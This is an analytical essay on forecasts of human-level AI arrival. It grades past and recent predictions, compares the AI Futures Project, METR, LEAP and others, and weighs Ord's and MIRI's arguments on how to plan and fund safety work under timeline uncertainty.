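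Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, opens with that range and describes a debate in San Francisco over whether AI is about to start rapidly improving itself. Demski's median of 2027, Legg's of 2028 and Yudkowsky's 2013 median of about 2035 have not yet passed either.

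Scoring the forecasts now is unfair to people who gave early dates, because only early dates have had time to fail. We can partly correct for this by assuming that human-level AI arrives in a particular year, then comparing how long each forecaster expected to wait with how long they would have waited.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait if it arrives in 2030 | Actual wait if it arrives in 2050 |
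|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 survey, median | 50 years | 58 years | 78 years |
| Yudkowsky's "real guess", 2002 | 6 to 13 years | 28 years | 48 years |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2013, median | about 23 years | about 18 years | about 38 years |
| Shulman, 2013, median | 70 years | 17 years | 37 years |

If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the 1972 survey's median will have been only eight years too early, which is very good for a forecast made more than half a century ahead. Yudkowsky's wait will have been two to five times as long as he expected in 2002, and Shulman's about a quarter as long as he expected in 2013, so their errors will be about equally large in proportion. If it arrives in 2050, Shulman's estimate will have been much better than Yudkowsky's.

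The medians from Kruel's interviews were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The first date has passed without its arrival, which is unsurprising because the forecast chance of that was 90%. Suppose one person held all three medians as a forecast, with the probability spread evenly between the dates. By the end of 2026, the dates they had ruled out would account for 14% of the probability. Half of the remaining 86% would fall before about 2041, so if they had learned only that human-level AI hadn't arrived, their median should be six years later than it was.

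Kruel asked about technical work such as mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced most. AI could therefore meet his definition of human-level AI years before it meets one that covers nearly every occupation, and 2035 no longer looks early for meeting his.

### Should Yudkowsky's early misses count against him?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used Yudkowsky's early predictions to argue that people trusted him too much. Yudkowsky was by then saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and many newcomers were inclined to believe him because he had probably thought about the danger longer than anyone else. Garfinkel agreed that newcomers should study Yudkowsky's arguments, but he thought Yudkowsky's probabilities deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on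 the subject.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and he gave several examples. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel also cited the dates that Yudkowsky gave in 2001 for his own team's AI. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers making a breakthrough in a basement with very little computing power, but progress since then has used enormous amounts of computing power and data.

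Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was barely into his twenties when he made the first two predictions, that he had called the 2001 date only a guess that depended heavily on funding, and that he had since disowned what he wrote in those years. They compared judging him by it to judging someone by a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age himself, but he thought the nanotechnology prediction still counted because it was so similar to the current one. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more certain than almost anyone else that a new technology would soon kill everybody. The early belief was also a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute.

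Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the whole approach. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people without such a record have never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and then taking the resulting worldview seriously, because trust is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

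Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly supported its main claim, because it never weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience. He had said from the start that the examples were "cherry-picked", but he regretted not explaining how he found them. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Yudkowsky's early predictions remain part of his record even though he disowned them, but it matters whether he would make the same mistake again. He had given up on his untested seed AI design by 2013, and his median from that year now looks a good deal better than Shulman's. Anyone who had dismissed that estimate because of his 2001 miss would have been worse informed. His early misses are a good reason to distrust his certainty, but a much weaker reason to assume that his later dates are too early.

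### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

We can't fully score a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives, but we can already score forecasts of the steps along the way. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He compared what had happened with his own predictions and those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Some of his predictions came from a March 2025 article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he made others in August 2025 as a member of LEAP.

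| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
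| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but he still greatly underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, you would have forecast well by expecting what they predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months.

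AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores −3.8 bits on the logarithmic scoring rule. The LEAP experts had been more optimistic than the surveyed researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

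Todd gave two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast a rate between the slower and faster ones. He also misread how test scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to get from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who saw the earlier two-point gain and expects the same again from 10% will predict 12% when the score reaches 20%.

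Experts in a later LEAP survey made the same kind of mistake. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the measured figure rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Measured in doublings, about nine-tenths of the growth experts expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

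The praise for company leaders needs some qualification. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned AI Forecast Ledger website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September. The prediction of a mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims and five is a tiny sample, so this hardly refutes Todd. Amodei's prediction may well fit Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long, but Musk's has already failed by a wider margin than "slightly too optimistic" suggests.

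Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about test results and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Someone who thinks test results are weak evidence about real jobs can accept nearly all of his findings and still expect human-level AI to arrive late.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts in public so often that you can see what changed them. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI automating all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year.

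The group's simplest method is to compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the things they could count had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, each month of the scenario takes about a month and a half. The 21 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

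They also have a mathematical model that tracks how much computing power AI companies have and how efficiently they use it. The first milestone in early versions was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. They estimated when it would arrive by extrapolating the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

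In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought that task length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, down from three.

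A year's work is about 2,000 hours. Going from 1.5-hour tasks to tasks of that length takes a little over ten doublings. At four months each, that is about three and a half years, which would be late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, so it depended on the doublings speeding up. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether they will, and nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder.

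Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged both problems in August and added two other methods, one based on revenue. They preferred the other, which starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. If it makes them *u* times as fast, the extra speed is *u* − 1, and the simple version of the method assumes that this extra speed doubles at a steady rate. The number of months until the Automated Coder is then

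D × log₂((*u*₁ − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))

where *D* is the doubling time in months, *u*₀ is today's speed-up and *u*₁ is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2 times and 20 times. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The starting figure is hard to measure. In one METR study, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part and work without it. Anthropic's employees estimated a speedup of 4 times on average, and they may well have overestimated. The formula gives May 2029 if the starting figure is 1.2 instead of 2, and September 2027 if it is 4.

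The full model put Kokotajlo's median at November 2027, Brendan Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030, assuming that companies go as fast as they can. Lifland gave the Automated Coder, which covers only programming, a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. This 80% interval, from one of the most detailed forecasts anyone has made, runs from ten months to 44 years, which is fairly close to "one month or fifty years".

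### Why the group now expects 2027

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

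The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

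AI would have to make researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold. Progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow just because researchers work faster.

The group then projected the date in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is done by AI gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

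They also filtered the futures simulated by their old model, each of which has different assumptions about factors such as how much better algorithms can get. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

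Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right and only some of its settings are wrong. But nearly all of this model's futures failed the test, so the answer comes from the few unusual ones that passed. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

METR's figure is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how you analyse the test results, and falls to 1.4 when you include models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR's different methods mostly agree about the date, but several rely on data from Anthropic, and a misleading picture of that company would affect all of those.

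Still, the acceleration would matter even if it were not exactly twofold. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The new forecasts for 2027 seem reasonable as a serious possibility but less convincing as a precise date, because the same group's most aggressive model was so far off only three months earlier.

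### Where other forecasters stand

Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

He was most impressed by the progress in mathematics, where AI does best at well-defined problems with checkable answers. Critics point out that it has not shown it can invent new fields or ask deep questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can test that. An AI that tries many combinations of known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress without a new theory. If he is right, McCarthy's missing ideas may be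 easier to find than McCarthy expected.

Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

The shortest forecast comes from the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich. One of its predictions for the coming year is, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition or probability, so nobody will be able to grade it fairly. Another prediction, that a team of AIs will beat human-led research on models given equal time and computing power, is much easier to check. Of the report's previous ten predictions, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. In an essay accompanying *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich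 (2026) says that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

The experts on LEAP gave much later dates. Their survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median estimate of the year was 2050.

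The panel's experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers these figures to 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the median from the commonly quoted 2050 to about 2057.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, fall between these groups. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo in November, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* reports Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in mid-2026, Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

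| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Alexander, mid-2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
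| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 40% by 2050 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

The estimates in the first and last rows of the table are more than twenty years apart, partly because they are for different milestones. A company could have superhuman AI researchers before anyone could buy an AI that outperforms lawyers and accountants.

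One person's estimates can differ by about ten years depending on which milestone counts as human-level AI. Alexander gave a median of 2034 for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected a further wait, with a median of ten years, before AI actually did even half of those jobs, because companies need time to adopt it and regulators may delay it.

Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP's panel, though. The project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gives roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow by the end of that year. That second milestone is about as demanding as LEAP's, apart from the limit on cost and the need for the panel to agree. Answering LEAP's question would probably move the project's dates by a few years at most, so most of the gap must be a real disagreement. Erdil's date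 also suggests a real disagreement. If "full automation" includes physical work, he is forecasting something harder than LEAP's AGI and still expects it sooner than the panel does.

Definitions of human-level AI matter less to people who expect AI to speed up AI research, because they think the later milestones will soon follow the first. If progress stays at an ordinary pace, the same milestones could be decades apart. You therefore can't neatly divide the gap between estimates into years caused by definitions and years caused by other assumptions.

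### Will AI speed up AI research?

Erdil said that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about a "software-only singularity", in which companies have a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data, but AI keeps finding better ways to use them. Each improvement produces AI that is better at finding the next one. If this continues for long enough before it stops, Erdil said, the world might get ten years of progress in six months.

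He put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thought the evidence was too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over AI research in 2027, and he expected today's weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. If he raised the 20% to 55% and changed nothing else, and if full automation soon followed such an explosion, his median would move to about 2029. A difference of 35 percentage points on one question can therefore shift the median by about a decade. Patel reports that the two men agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, even though "2027" and "2040" look far apart.

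Nobody has the evidence to settle the question. Alexander calls it one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because we have never seen research with far more talent than computing power. More talent might achieve little if every idea has to wait for a chip to test it on. METR's report is evidence that AI can already speed up research at one company, but doubling the pace is far less than making ten years of progress in six months.

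Faster progress on tests won't necessarily bring the two sides together either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how much test scores reflect progress towards human-level AI. Where Lifland counts a high score as a step towards automation, Erdil may conclude only that AI has become good at the test.

### Who was asked, and when

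When LEAP asked about AGI, experts and superforecasters gave similar median years, 2050 and 2047. Forecasts varied more between groups for a nearer milestone, AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

A bigger difference may be between people who answer a survey and people who publish forecasts on their own initiative. LEAP recruits its experts from across science, industry, economics and policy. The AI Futures Project is a handful of people who took short timelines seriously enough to make them their job, so they are as self-selected as the early AGI researchers were. They may also know more than most of the LEAP panel, and according to Todd's evidence, the experts who expected slow progress have recently been the ones who were wrong.

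LEAP's experts also answered earlier, in April and May 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's report. Patel and the AI Futures Project gave their current dates in November, and both had changed them a lot since the summer. Some of the gap between them and the panel may close when LEAP next asks about AGI, but the panel changes its views slowly. Over the nine months to spring 2026, 74% of its members moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale of how much AI would affect society by 2040.

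The typical expert is also far from sure of 2050. The middle half of the panel's forecast runs from 2039 to 2065, a span of 26 years, longer than the 23 years between 2027 and 2050. Murphy and colleagues found similar uncertainty across LEAP's earlier questions, where only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement among experts and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

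## What should people do if it could be soon or decades away?

LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project disagree by more than twenty years, and people have to choose careers, fund research and write laws before anyone finds out who is right. In March 2026 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *Broad Timelines* that most of these people should spread their probability over many years and plan for human-level AI to arrive in any of them, rather than adopt either forecast.

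### Ord's broad timelines

Part of Ord's case rests on how much well-informed people disagree. If you hold a narrow range of dates, you have to think that experts whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be better judges than you. But when two equally good forecasters disagree, each should be the better judge about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can assess all their evidence.

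Individual experts' distributions are wide too. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagined a smart policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo had no idea, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thought this conclusion was a better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

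Ord's forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said he couldn't rule out that it would arrive in nine months, or that it had already been developed in secret, though he thought the latter unlikely. Both forecasts came before METR's October report on Anthropic, so the early end may deserve more weight now than he gave it.

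Ord worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will assume whichever date is most convenient, or wait for the experts to agree. He compares the uncertainty to that facing a town near a volcano, which some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it only plans to evacuate and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

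He therefore wants governments and universities to put somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because that is when people will be least prepared. Cotton-Barratt had already made a similar argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on AI risk later, so an hour of work now should achieve more than an hour then. In a summary of that report, he argued that people may invest too little in preparing for early AI, even if it is unlikely, because they won't get another chance to prepare for it.

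Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He once thought he had no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting planning, writing and publication. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Even a project that lost half its value this way would be better than one that did a tenth as much good. Giving What We Can, which Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members.

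This calculation works well for a five-year project. But Ord's median was only about 12 years away when he wrote, so by his estimate a project that needs 15 years will probably finish too late.

The best time to do a piece of work depends on its kind as well as its length. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) points out that people see distant dangers less clearly, so detailed work on a particular danger can be better aimed if it is done later. Work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow is worth more early on.

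### Objections to Ord's argument

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Broad Timelines* on LessWrong, agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thought early arrival would be more dangerous, and also easier to prepare for because less would have changed by then. He also thought that work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, and that this is less true the other way around.

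Greenblatt's objection is about where an hour of work does the most good, so he can agree with everything Ord says about uncertainty. Another commenter doubted that preparing for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late. The commenter wrote that Anthropic and others argue they should be at the forefront to make AI safe because it could come soon, and that they then push the forefront forward.

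Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two people separately estimated how good the future would be in each world if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Both rated 2035 highest, about 30 to 50% better than 2027, mainly because they thought a few people were more likely to seize power if AI arrived early. On those estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

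Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly manage this, so they should focus on early arrival. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively aim for 2045. The two estimators admitted they might have ranked the worlds differently on another day, so their numbers are more useful for showing how to think about the choice than for making it.

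Another objection on LessWrong was that Ord's threshold combines events that could happen years apart. His essay mentions AI that could take over, a doubled pace of progress, and AI making half of people permanently unemployable. One commenter found it plausible that AI would do most jobs for years but still be too weak at some kinds of thinking to take over. Another replied that such AI would probably think about algorithms at least 100 times as fast as the human research community, so it could get through ten years of human thinking in about five weeks. After a month of retraining, the commenter argued, it would be far beyond human level.

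Ord replied to a similar criticism in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Broad Timelines*. He agreed that his examples were vague and could happen at different times, but he wanted to forecast the deadline for pausing development or solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. If he used a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how long before or after it the deadline fell. People would also get stuck on the last 1%, which might be jobs that only a human can be legally responsible for. This is a good reason to plan around his threshold, but the threshold's vagueness makes his 2038 date hard to check.

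A commenter there also said that people working on AI risk were not hedging well. If AI arrives early, researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time, so the commenter wanted to shift some effort from alignment to delaying AI.

### MIRI's case for acting before the date is known

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, its researchers expect the timing to stay uncertain until superintelligence is imminent or already exists. Governments that want to prevent it will therefore have to act before anyone knows how much time is left. Yudkowsky argued that individuals will get no fire alarm, and this extends his argument to states.

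MIRI's researchers would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but they would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need between zero and two more innovations as significant as the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. Ord leaves a 10% chance of waiting more than a century, so MIRI's range is much narrower than his.

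MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a round-up of its recent work, describes an opinion piece in The Hill urging the US government to lead a global halt to frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until people can build it safely. It argues that humanity could probably survive most AI catastrophes, but that AI able to permanently disempower people would plausibly lead to extinction.

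The argument has roughly these steps:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence before people know how to make it safe, humanity will probably not survive.
2. Nobody knows how close it is, and this is unlikely to change in time.
3. Governments need time to agree on a halt and enforce it.
4. Therefore they should start now.

Ignorance about the date supports only the second step. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be harmless could agree that nobody knows when it will arrive and still see no reason for a halt. But if you accept the first step, waiting for a reliable date is very risky. If a halt takes five years to negotiate, Ord's forecast implies about a one in five chance that starting today would already be too late.

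Ord also favours a moratorium on superintelligence, so his position is closer to MIRI's than their arguments about timing suggest. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" implies that development restarts automatically, whereas lifting a moratorium requires a good reason.

They differ more about how much warning governments will get. If progress is gradual, Ord expects increasingly capable AI to make the danger obvious, so American and Chinese leaders may eventually agree to things they would reject today. That leaves some room for institutions and treaties that take years to build. But he warns that if AI speeds up its own development, the smaller accidents that would otherwise prompt governments to act might not happen first. In that case MIRI would be right that governments will act too late if they wait for clearer evidence.

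### The costs of acting early

People who urge action because AI might come soon can lose credibility if it doesn't. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". If AI arrives in 2035 or later, people may have already dismissed those who warned about it by the time their advice is most needed.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it can be right to warn people about a serious danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Careful wording can reduce the harm if the danger doesn't come that soon. Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* preferred to leave out forecasts, saying they cause panic and give people something to quibble with. MIRI's argument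 doesn't depend on a particular year, so an uneventful 2027 won't refute it. But people can tire of a warning with no end date, and may ignore it even though nobody has shown it to be wrong.

People who expect AI soon may also give up projects that would have been worth finishing. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. It came out in time to persuade some readers to work on those threats. In an online discussion of 5-10 year versus 15-20 year timelines, one person was "extremely worried" about drastic gambles that make sense only if you are sure AI is close. This person argued that even people with quite early median estimates should usually expect such gambles to lose more if AI comes late than they gain if it comes soon.

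A rule can also help if transformative AI arrives soon but backfire if it arrives later. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord says the White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up.

A moratorium has similar risks. It could provoke a backlash, or let computing power pile up while many companies wait just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. Ord replies that a long moratorium might come to seem normal and discourage companies from investing in superintelligence. If stockpiled chips were the problem, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

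Governments could avoid some of these problems by preparing to slow AI development before they decide whether to do it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz discusses a letter in which employees of leading AI companies ask for the ability to slow down. People can sign it even if they think it isn't yet time to do so. Preparation would shorten the delay that makes MIRI's argument urgent, but somebody would still have to decide when to act, probably without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

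### Dividing a fund between two projects

Suppose a fund wants to make the arrival of human-level AI safer. It can support a two-year project, such as training regulators to respond to an emergency, or a fifteen-year project, such as building a new research field. For now, assume that each project helps only if it finishes before human-level AI arrives.

The fund's only forecast is "one month or fifty years". It can spread the probability evenly over the years, which gives a median of 25 years, or evenly over the logarithm of time, which gives a median of two years.

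| Chance of finishing in time | Even over years | Even over the logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 96% | 50% |
| Fifteen-year project | 70% | 19% |

If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, the fund should put all its money into one project. With the even spread, the long project is the better choice if it would do at least 1.4 times as much good as the short one. With the logarithmic spread, it would have to do at least 2.7 times as much. If it would do twice as much, the fund should therefore give it all the money with the even spread and none with the logarithmic one.

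Usually extra money brings diminishing returns. Suppose the good a project does grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money does twice as much good. Let *p* be the short project's chance of finishing in time and *q* the long project's, and suppose that the long project does *r* times as much good for the same money if both finish. The best share for the long project is then

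(rq)² / ((rq)² + p²)

| If the long project does | Its best share, even over years | Its best share, even over the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| as much good | 35% | 12% |
| twice as much good | 68% | 36% |
| five times as much good | 93% | 78% |

The best share ranges from 12% to 93%, even though the range of dates is the same. The fund has to estimate how likely each date is and how much good each project would do, and "one month or fifty years" doesn't provide either estimate.

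How long the benefits last also matters. Suppose the long project does twice as much good, but the regulators' training is out of date if AI takes more than fifteen years to arrive. The long project's best share then rises from 68% to 97% with the even spread, and from 36% to 59% with the logarithmic one.

An unfinished project may also have value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could give an incomplete line of safety research to capable AIs and ask them to continue it. This works only if those AIs are trustworthy enough to do safety research. In the earlier case where the regulators' training stays useful, the long project might do half its good if AI arrives after two years but before the project is finished. Its best shares would then be 75% and 65%, so the choice of spread would matter much less.

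In the original example, with diminishing returns and a long project that does twice as much good, a fund that can't choose between the spreads can split its money equally and still achieve at least 98% of the best possible result under either one. Putting everything into the short project loses 43% if the even spread is right, and putting everything into the long one loses 40% if the logarithmic spread is right. An equal split is less safe if the long project would do five times as much good, because it then loses 13% under the even spread.

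A person can't divide a career as easily as a fund divides money, but Ord doesn't think each person needs to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible one. A student could therefore spend ten years training for a senior government job while people already in government plan for AI arriving next year. One LessWrong commenter found Ord's argument heartening for people who are too young or have too little money to help much if AI comes soon.
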